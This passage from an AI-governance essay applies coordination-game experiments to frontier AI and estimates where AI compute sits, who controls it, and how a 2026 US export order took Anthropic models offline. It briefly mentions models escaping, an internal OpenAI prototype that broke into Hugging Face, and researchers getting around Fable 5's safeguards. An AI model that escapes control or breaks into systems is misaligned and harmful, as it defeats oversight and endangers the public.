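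Slow growth helped, but it failed nearly half the time even with informed newcomers. Across all the sessions, 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest number came in a round when somebody joined. One group came to expect the number to drop by one with each arrival, and several members lowered their own choices in advance. Weber also mentions an experiment in which a manager decided how fast the group should grow. All four managers went too fast at first, and the lowest number dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and ended with twelve players at 6 and 7.

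Weber's newcomers had not come from a group that coordinated poorly. Salmon and Weber (2011), in *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups*, tested a harder case, in which members of an unsuccessful group could move into a successful one. They compared free movement with two restrictions, a limit of one entrant per round and an entry exam, and found that both restrictions preserved good coordination.

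Slow entry also helped in a game where each player gains by contributing less, whatever the others do. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, began with two cooperative players and added four from a less cooperative group. Cooperation deteriorated almost immediately when all four arrived at once, but lasted much longer when one arrived every second round. In a third version, members voted on how many people to let in. These groups cooperated well but stopped growing early, and recently admitted members were the most opposed to further entry.

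For frontier AI, these results favor admitting new decision-makers one at a time, each only after the last consistently follows the existing standards. Newcomers would need an equivalent of the record Weber gave his players, such as the others' safety procedures, incident reports and some evidence that they follow their own rules. A new host counts as a newcomer only if it brings a new decision-maker.

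The voting result is harder to apply. Ranehill and colleagues designed their game so that a large cooperative group earned more than a small one, which made it a mistake to stop early. Nobody knows whether the world would gain from another country training frontier models. Either way, the countries that already train them would have commercial and military reasons to keep others out, and could present those reasons as concern for safety.

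### Choosing partners

The most successful groups in this literature could choose whom to interact with. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, used the original game's payoffs, in points, with groups of 8 and 24 students in Maastricht. In each round, players picked a number and marked the people they wanted to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. The lowest number among a player's partners set that player's pay, which then shrank in proportion to the share of the group the player was not interacting with. A player with no partners earned nothing.

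First-round choices in the groups of eight were similar whether or not players could choose their partners, but later choices moved in opposite directions. Nine of the ten groups of eight that could choose partners reached a lowest choice of 7 within ten rounds, and the tenth group's average stayed above 6 from then on. In the groups of 24, the average choice over all 30 rounds was 6.83 when players could choose their partners and 1.78 when they could not.

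Players got there by excluding members who picked low numbers. They dropped a partner 0.6 percent of the time when the partner's number was at least as high as their own, and 38.5 percent of the time when it was lower than their own and the lowest among all their contacts. In about 72 percent of those latter cases, the excluded player then picked a higher number. The others let such players back in, so from the ninth round on, at least 94 percent of the possible pairs in the groups of eight were interacting. Exclusion was rare by the end, but the threat of it probably kept the numbers high.

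Excluding someone can lower a player's own earnings. In a group of eight where six players pick 7 and two pick 6, a player at 7 who deals with everyone earns 110 points. Excluding the two at 6 raises the lowest number to 7 but leaves the player with only five of seven possible partners, so the player earns five-sevenths of 130, or about 93 points. If the two had picked 1, the player would have earned only 10 points by keeping them and clearly would have done better by excluding them. In slightly more than half of the actual cases, players who excluded someone earned less in that round than they would have otherwise.

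In the published version of the paper, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) add that the result held when they changed the payoffs or what players could see of each other's choices, and even when exclusion did the excluded player no material harm. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their group and let groups merge, which produced large, well-coordinated groups in most cases.

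These findings support admitting a new host conditionally, provided that existing members can check whether it meets the conditions and can withdraw the benefits if it stops meeting them. The obvious benefit is access to advanced chips, which the United States has made conditional for the United Arab Emirates.

In the Maastricht experiment, exclusion put pressure on the careless player and protected everyone else, because that player's low number no longer affected them. But cutting a country off from trade or research doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes there. Exclusion can still have both effects if the country depends on imported chips, because it can't carry out the training without them. A country that makes its own chips, or already has enough, can go on training outside the group, and the others remain exposed to its mistakes. Exclusion is therefore promising against careless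 newcomers but weak against an established rival.

### From students to states

The players in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums. Even in the higher-stakes version, the Copenhagen players could earn at most about $0.81 a round. A fivefold increase in payments changed nothing there, so somewhat larger payments probably wouldn't either, but a government that fears a catastrophe has far more at stake. States and companies also make decisions through committees and specialists, which may help them coordinate. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of five coordinated better when each player was a team instead of an individual.

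The standard game also gives every player the same costs and benefits. *Inequality in minimum-effort coordination* (Feldhaus, Rockenbach and Zeppenfeld, 2020) found that players were worse at reaching the best outcome when it paid some of them more than others. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes two-player experiments in which unequal players began with mismatched expectations of each other, which could delay agreement on the best result. Frontier developers differ in size, wealth and how far ahead they are, so the success rates for equal players probably overstate how well these developers would coordinate.

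A more serious difference is that AI developers can't easily see how careful their rivals are. In the laboratory, the experimenter announces the true lowest number after every round, so everybody knows at once if somebody has been careless. Nobody does this for AI developers, and accidents are a poor substitute. A developer with a 5 percent chance of a disaster each year has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and its rivals might mistake that record for good practice. Weber's experiments with uninformed newcomers suggest what happens when people have to guess at each other's standards. Inspection could supply some of the missing information, but rivals may refuse it.

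Rivalry probably matters most. The students had no reason to want each other to do badly, whereas states in a race may care about relative gains. Suppose we change the original game so that it has two players, and one of them is willing to give up $0.10 to cost the other $0.20. If both are at 7, that player can do this by dropping to 6, and the same is true at every number down to 2. The only equilibrium left is the one where both pick 1. The more a player would lose by lowering its own number, the stronger the rivalry has to be before it does so.

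Experiments with competition have mostly not tested this case. Riedl and colleagues cite one in which whole groups had to outperform each other, which made the members of each group more likely to coordinate on high numbers. This result may not mean that rival alliances would keep their own members careful, because a group in this game gets ahead by choosing higher numbers, while in the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, safety slows a team down. Competition between alliances could instead push their members toward less care.

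## Counts of where the computers stand

In the minimum-effort game, most pairs reached the best outcome, but most groups of three did not. So it would help to know whether frontier training has two possible hosts or twenty, even though a new host country doesn't always bring a new decision-maker. Hosts are easier to count than decision-makers because large buildings and imported chips leave public traces. But the published evidence can support almost any number from two to thirty-nine countries, depending on what one counts.

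### Where customers can rent AI chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins looked at which countries six large cloud companies rented out AI chips from in October 2023. Three of the companies were American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each sells computing from "regions", groups of linked data centers near a particular city, and customers can see which chips each region offers. The researchers checked 187 regions for Nvidia's main AI chips, including the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100, which was then the newest.

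Thirty-nine countries had at least one cloud region, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China, and 30 of them had AI chips. In 17, customers could rent A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training. The researchers called these countries the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which may be too slow for training but can handle inference. All other countries formed a "Compute Desert". Only the United States and the Netherlands had H100s. The count therefore ranges from 2 to 39 countries, depending on the hardware required.

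The researchers also interviewed ten experts about why the best chips were so concentrated. Few customers train large models, and those who do can usually send the work to a distant data center without losing much speed, so a cloud company has little reason to spread its training chips around the world. Inference is different because people notice the delay when a voice assistant runs on another continent. US export controls explain the absence of H100s in China.

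The main weakness of this method is that it counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, 27 to 22, but most of China's offered only V100s. The cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, and none of the ten experts could or would give figures.

The census also left out Google's own AI chips, companies' private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland, for example, appears in it as having no AI chips, although its LUMI supercomputer had 11,912 from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The census is also out of date. In 2023 Malaysia had a single region with V100s, and the United Arab Emirates had no region with any of these chips. Malaysia now has one of the largest AI data centers in the world.

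### National shares of compute

Epoch AI adds up computing power instead of counting countries. It compiles a database of GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips that can work together, from company announcements, news reports and similar sources. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance in this database and China had 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

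This method misses unreported clusters. The US Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture, so trade records show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a newer analysis published in October 2026, combines these records with estimates of China's own production. It estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

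Chips that cross more than one border can go missing from trade records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

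The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar estimates of the American share, which is good evidence that it is close to three-quarters. Their estimates for China, 15 and 10 percent, are less consistent. Some of that difference may reflect a real change, since American purchases grew quickly after May 2025, but both figures depend on guesses about chips that nobody reports publicly.

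These shares are one reason people speak of two AI powers, while the census found dozens of countries because it counted any country with any number of suitable chips. But a small national share doesn't prove that a country can't host frontier training. In September 2026 the data centers that Epoch AI tracks individually had about 13.9 million H100-equivalents, according to a copy of the data published by Globaia (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share of the world's AI compute at 44 percent, which implies a world total of about 32 million. If 18 percent of that was outside the United States and China, the other countries had almost 6 million between them, about four times as much as the largest single data center has today. That would be more than enough for frontier training if it were in one place, but it is spread over dozens of countries, so most of them have too little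 at any one site.

National totals also include many chips that aren't used for frontier training. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

### The largest single sites

Frontier training needs a very large number of closely linked chips, so the size of a country's largest site is a more useful measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate this. They identify the cooling equipment in satellite pictures, calculate how much heat it can remove, and infer how much power the computers can draw. They then estimate the computing capacity from the chips the owner probably installed at the time. If they already know the type and number of chips, they use those instead, which is more reliable.

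They also have to decide whether a finished building is in use. At Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, they concluded one building was in use because it looked complete, cars were parked outside, and colored smears in the satellite image suggested the cooling fans were turning.

The table compares operating sites in five countries. The estimates come from three Epoch AI sources (its late November 2026 ranking, *DayOne Nusajaya* and *Huawei Horinger*) and, for Norway and Australia, from the data that Globaia copied in September.

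| Site | Country | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Capacity compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 | 584,000 | 40% |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 | 5.5% |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | 42 | 51,000 | 3.4% |
| Southgate Melbourne | Australia | 41 | 46,000 | 3.2% |

The five largest sites in the world by computing capacity are all in the United States, and they change quickly. Earlier in November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which made Horinger about 7 percent as large. A later estimate for Colossus 2 differs from that one by more than four times Horinger's capacity.

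Sites can rank differently by power than by computing capacity. Horinger draws about 14 percent as much power as Colossus 2 but has only 5.5 percent of its capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, also in China, draws 169 megawatts but has only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. The Norwegian site has more capacity with a quarter of the power. A threshold in megawatts therefore makes China look closer to the United States than a threshold in H100-equivalents does.

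The next table shows how many countries have a known site above a given size. The last column adds two openings that Epoch AI expects in December 2026. Another building at Horinger would bring that site to 104,000 H100-equivalents, and a new campus in Abu Dhabi would open with its first 253,000.

| Minimum size of one site (H100-equivalents) | Countries with a known operating site that large | With the sites due in December 2026 |
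|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5: United States, Malaysia, China, Norway, Australia | 6: adds the UAE |
| 75,000 | 3: United States, Malaysia, China | 4: adds the UAE |
| 100,000 | 2: United States, Malaysia | 4: adds China and the UAE |
| 250,000 | 2: United States, Malaysia | 3: adds the UAE |
| 600,000 | 1: United States | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1: United States | 1 |

The row for 250,000 comes closest to current practice. OpenAI needed roughly two of the eight buildings at Abilene to train GPT-6 Astra, and two buildings have about that much capacity. There are two known hosts at this threshold, but China isn't one of them because its largest known site is only a third of the required size.

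China can probably host frontier training. Epoch AI describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else in AI development. Its estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. The Horinger site has the equivalent of about 4 percent of that total. Either China has spread its chips over many sites or it has larger sites that Epoch AI hasn't found, and both are plausible. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites tracked in September were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

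All the counts in the table are therefore minimums, and those at the lower thresholds are probably much too low. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a possible range of 30 to 79 percent. Many smaller countries would pass a threshold with sites below 100 megawatts, which are hard to find. American sites are easier to study because local governments there often publish building and air-quality permits online. Errors in the estimates for individual sites can also change the counts. If the estimate for Horinger is wrong by a factor of 1.4, its true capacity could be as low as 58,000 or as high as 113,000, a range wide enough to move China across two of the thresholds.

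Malaysia's place in the table is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. It also counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are close together, usually within about 10 kilometers, whether or not a fast network connects them. If the connections at Nusajaya are slow, the site might need new equipment before it could train a frontier model.

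### Why no single threshold is right

A small site can often do the same training run as a large one if it has more time. With chips working at a quarter of their peak speed, the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier cost calculation would take about 3 days at Colossus 2, 8 days at Nusajaya, 58 days at Horinger and 92 days at the Norwegian site. These times assume that each site can use all its chips on one job equally well, which favors Horinger, the Chinese site, because H100-equivalents measure only peak performance.

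A government that considers a run of this size dangerous should therefore count Norway and Australia among the places where it could happen. If the government wants to know who can compete with the leading developers, it should use a much higher threshold. A developer that takes three months to finish a run can't test as many ideas as a rival that takes three days, and the leading models will have improved by the time its run ends.

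The required size also keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site then was a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has almost exactly that capacity now, so it would have been one of the best places in the world to train a model in 2024.

One solution is to set the threshold as a fraction of the largest site, so that it doesn't become obsolete within a year. Measured against Colossus 2, a 5 percent threshold is about 74,000 H100-equivalents, which the United States, Malaysia and China all meet. China falls short at 10 percent, and only the United States meets 50 percent. But a relative threshold can also hide a growing danger. If today's models can already do serious harm, a country that can train one of them remains a concern even after the largest site has grown tenfold.

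Countries can also combine sites, as American developers already do on a small scale by training across neighboring buildings. China has far more compute in total than at any one of its known sites, so it would gain more from fast connections between data centers than from one more building the size of those at Horinger. Its national total may be a better guide than its largest site to what it could do in an emergency, though not to what it can do easily now.

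### Plans counted as capacity

Some rankings overstate computing capacity by counting data centers that don't exist yet. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credited the UAE with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, second to the United States with 39.7 million. But Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world in January 2026 was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The ten countries in the ranking add up to 79 million, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate.

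The figures probably come from Epoch AI's cluster database, which lists planned clusters alongside operating ones. Epoch AI labels the planned ones clearly, but anyone who adds up a whole column includes them. For five countries, a handful of planned clusters accounts for nearly everything in the ranking:

| Country | H100-equivalents in the 2025 ranking | Largest planned clusters in Epoch AI's database | Planned opening |
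|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million | 22.5 million | 2029–2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | 2028–2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 2027 |

South Korea's 5.1 million, for instance, came from a single data center that had not been built. The UAE's total seems to count part of one planned campus twice, adding 2.5 million for the first gigawatt to 20 million for the full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI based the 20 million on the campus's announced power capacity and the likely efficiency of chips in 2030, and called it "a very rough estimate".

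The American total is also inflated, since it is hard to reach 39.7 million without including a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI put at 20 million and marked as unlikely. China's total is too low because little is known about its plans. The ranking lists 230 Chinese clusters, more than the 187 in the United States, but with a combined total of only 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.5 percent of the ten-country total, while China's share of operating performance in the same year was 15 percent.

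Voronoi (2025), a data graphics website, presented the same figures as current and added that about 188,000 chips supported the UAE's 23 million H100 equivalents. Each chip would then have to match about 122 H100s, but a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips in these data centers, matches about 2.5.

Plans can be useful evidence of where computers may be in a few years, but computers that aren't running yet can't be used to train a model or cause an accident today. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the Abu Dhabi campus still had no computers in operation on November 18, 2026. The planned December opening is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest detailed satellite picture of the site was a year old. American plans also slip. In 2025, Epoch AI listed a 1.5-gigawatt Microsoft site in Wisconsin for 2026, but Microsoft paused the second phase, and Epoch AI now expects completion in 2028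 at 2.3 gigawatts.

### Where the computers may stand by 2030

Most of the AI compute that will exist in 2030 hasn't been built. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued for three more years, the chips installed by the end of 2026 would make up about a sixteenth of the world's compute at the end of 2029. Even if growth slowed to a doubling every 18 months, they would make up about a quarter. National shares in 2030 will therefore depend mostly on which countries get the chips made from now on.

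The United States received a larger share of new compute in early 2026 than in the period since 2022 as a whole. The five largest planned sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American. They are due to be completed in 2027 and 2028, and each would draw between 1.5 and 2.3 gigawatts.

China's share depends heavily on Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined compute advantage of about 99 to 1. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking their circuits in layers, but the first AI chip with this design isn't due until 2030. These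 figures cover only Huawei's production, so China's total compute could fall less far behind if it can import chips or rent them abroad.

Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The Wisconsin site would have about 4.6 million by then, if it gets as much computing power per megawatt as Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi. Horinger would then have about 3 percent of the Wisconsin site's computing power, a smaller share than it has of Colossus 2's today.

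The number of host countries could grow even if the American share stays at three-quarters, because a quarter of a much larger total is enough for several big sites. The Abu Dhabi campus could reach 1 gigawatt and about 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, in Epoch AI's median estimate. The projects in France, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia would each exceed a million if their builders complete them, although some were little more than announcements when Epoch AI listed them in 2025. Six countries, including the United States, would then have a site with more than a million H100-equivalents, compared with one today. Malaysia would be a seventh if the threshold were instead a tenth of the size of the Wisconsin site, and that site were still the largest in the world. China would be an eighth only if it has, or builds, a much larger site than any Epoch AI has found there.

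## Who controls the computers, chips, money and researchers

Satellite images can show where a data center is and roughly how much it can compute, but not whose orders its staff follow. A government with no data center in its territory may still have power over a training run because one of its companies operates the data center or develops the model, or because its factories supply the chips. Some of these powers would let a government stop a run within hours, while others would only delay a run that has not started.

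### Who runs data centers outside the United States

In 2024, Richardson and colleagues searched for data center projects in 193 countries to find out how often a data center on foreign soil has an American or Chinese operator. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then checked the underlying news articles and announcements by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They left out the United States, where the American government already has authority.

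Few projects had published how many chips they contained, so the researchers used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Local company, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
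| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but theirs tend to be the expensive ones. The largest uncertainty is in the last row. If American companies operated every AI project without a known operator, their share of AI value would be 81 percent instead of 56. The researchers started from a list of well-known operators, of which ten were American, twelve Chinese and four from elsewhere, so they may have missed some smaller local companies. China publishes little about its data centers, which probably makes the Chinese share too low.

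Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the rest, the US government has a legal claim over 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76 percent of the total. Replacing the 48 percent with the AI figure of 56 percent raises the total to 80 percent. But the 54 percent isn't specific to AI. Epoch AI has since estimated that 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. If American companies operate 56 percent of the AI compute in other countries and none in China, the US government has a legal claim over about 82 percent.

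Such a claim would let the US government order an American operator to keep records of its largest customers, check developers' reports of their compute use, or stop serving a customer. A cloud company can do all this from its headquarters because it controls the machines. A company that only runs the building can cut the power, but it may not know what its tenants are computing.

The US government can't make the host country keep the electricity on or let inspectors in. Richardson and colleagues expect that it would usually have to negotiate with the host before using its claim. It has no such claim where the operator isn't American, which seems to be the case for more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. For those projects, it would have to rely on export controls, which reach further, since every AI project whose chips the researchers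 could identify used American designs.

China's position abroad is much weaker than America's. Among investments with a known operator, Chinese companies were the only source in eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, while American companies were the only source in 26. Only five countries had both Chinese and American operators, so the two governments would seldom have rival claims in the same country.

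A government's authority over an operator reduces weakest-link risk only if the government has a safety rule to enforce. Without one, the US government has the power to interrupt careless training but no settled reason to use it. A rule would let it hold an American-run site in Brazil to the same standard as one in Texas, so the new site would not necessarily add a new decision-maker.

### Owning chips and using them

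Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or any computers they rent abroad. If a third of China's compute was smuggled, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, the Chinese share was closer to 8 percent.

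Ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as the cloud company's, so OpenAI hardly appears in the ownership figures. Yet OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.3–2.2 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
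| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.0–2.5 million | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.8–1.7 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.6–1.6 million | Mostly Meta's own chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.6–0.7 million | Mostly its own chips |

The five developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that about 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so their share was a little under 40 percent. The rest went to other developers and to products such as the systems that choose advertisements and videos.

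OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest renters, are growing faster than the industry. Together they probably used 15 to 20 percent of running compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a large number of chip owners could end up serving very few developers.

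Control is harder to measure than ownership or use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI could presumably interrupt Anthropic's work by withdrawing the machines, subject to the contract, but Anthropic decides what to train on them and how to test it. Outside investors who jointly own some data centers, and lenders who can hold chips as security for a loan, also have some power to take the machines away. None of them has to understand the models trained on those machines, and a lender's carelessness doesn't make a model more likely to escape.

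### The supply chain behind the chips

Five companies design nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Four are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one, Huawei, is Chinese. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total compute, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

The American designers depend on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes virtually every leading AI chip outside China. It began production in the United States in 2025, but most of its output still comes from Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead in the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

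TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Dutch export licensing has kept these machines out of China. Japanese companies also make lithography machines, but only older types that are much less suitable for the most advanced chips.

None of these governments could use its place in the supply chain to stop a training run that has already begun on installed chips. Even if Taiwan halted all exports, some chips would still be on their way to data centers or waiting for installation. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, some 4 million more than Epoch AI assumes were running. If deliveries had stopped then, the world's working compute would have kept growing for about three months.

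The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a six-month halt in the supply of new chips would leave the stock about 42 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Developers could still train new models on the machines they had, as Epoch AI points out, but they would have to postpone any run that needed a larger cluster.

South Korea could cause a similar delay by withholding memory, since Micron would struggle to replace its two South Korean competitors at once. This would affect China too, because Huawei's production depends heavily on foreign memory. The United States can delay new chips through export controls and slow existing clusters by cutting off American replacement parts and software support. A Dutch ban would take the longest to have an effect, because factories could keep using the ASML machines they already have, at least until the machines needed service.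 The ban would mainly affect factories that open years later.

These powers are also hard to direct at careless developers alone. A chip that leaves Taiwan may go to a cloud company that rents it to hundreds of customers, and the Taiwanese government cannot know which of them will be careless. It could refuse to supply a whole country or company, but that would also cut off careful developers. China is the hardest case because it makes some chips itself. Foreign suppliers can keep its developers small, but a small developer may still have an accident.

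### How many developers, and from where

The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of compute use are all American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain can claim jurisdiction over the work its staff do there. Stanford HAI provides a wider count, based on Epoch AI's list of models notable for their performance, cost, popularity or influence. In 2025, American organizations produced 50 of these models, Chinese organizations 30 and South Korean organizations 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain had one each. The count includes models from at least eight Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot.

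There are therefore either 5 frontier developers, all based in one country, or at least 13, based in two. South Korea could be a third because it has produced notable models, but a notable model can be far behind the frontier.

Compute limits how many developers can compete at the largest scale. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate this limit from the largest run's share of all the compute used to train released models in a year. If the share is s, at most 1/s developers can each do a run that large. GPT-3 took 46 percent in 2020, so the limit was two developers. The largest model of 2022 took 15 percent, which raised the limit to six.

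Kumar and Manning combined past shares with forecasts of total compute to predict how many models would come within a factor of ten of the year's largest run. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. One developer can release several of these models, so the number of developers should be lower. The forecast covers only released models, so it would exclude one like the internal OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

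The number of models above the threshold grows much faster if the threshold stays fixed, because trailing developers keep reaching the level where the leaders used to be. In April 2025 there were two public models above 10^26 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81.

### A home state uses its power

The United States showed in June 2026 that a home state can restrict who uses a company's AI models, even abroad. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same new model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a license before any foreign national in any country could use either version. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

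The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown at 10:36 that evening. In about five hours, one government had cut off customers' access to both models worldwide, without needing consent from the countries where those customers lived or where the computers were located.

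The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 26 it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

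Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The US government therefore influenced more than one company, and not only through formal orders.

The order's legal basis was less secure. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Private letters that impose license requirements are common in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export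 Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, so other developers could not learn from it what standard they had to meet.

Washington's June 2026 order restricted access to finished models, taking Fable 5 away from its users, but did not tell Anthropic to stop training. A government that can restrict a domestic company's models could probably find a way to stop its training too, but the order didn't test that. It also didn't apply to foreign developers, and could not have. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, found that several other models could identify the same software flaws and reproduce the one demonstrated attack. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

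### Money

American companies were on course to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). In May 2026 Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

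Abecassis and colleagues argue that no mid-sized country can afford to stay at the frontier alone. They cite a projection that the hardware for the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The Abilene campus had cost about $31.2 billion by November 2026, including the buildings. The European Union's commitments to AI computing, which they put at more than €20 billion, would not have paid for that campus.

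Few developers can afford to stay at the frontier, but many more could pay for a single training run. By the earlier calculation, renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $225 million, which dozens of governments and many companies could raise.

Investors' home governments have little power to stop a training run. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of their data center construction out of their own profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed outside money, so a government that barred its investors from funding them could delay their next data center until they found other investors. This influence shrinks as the two companies earn more. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

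### Researchers

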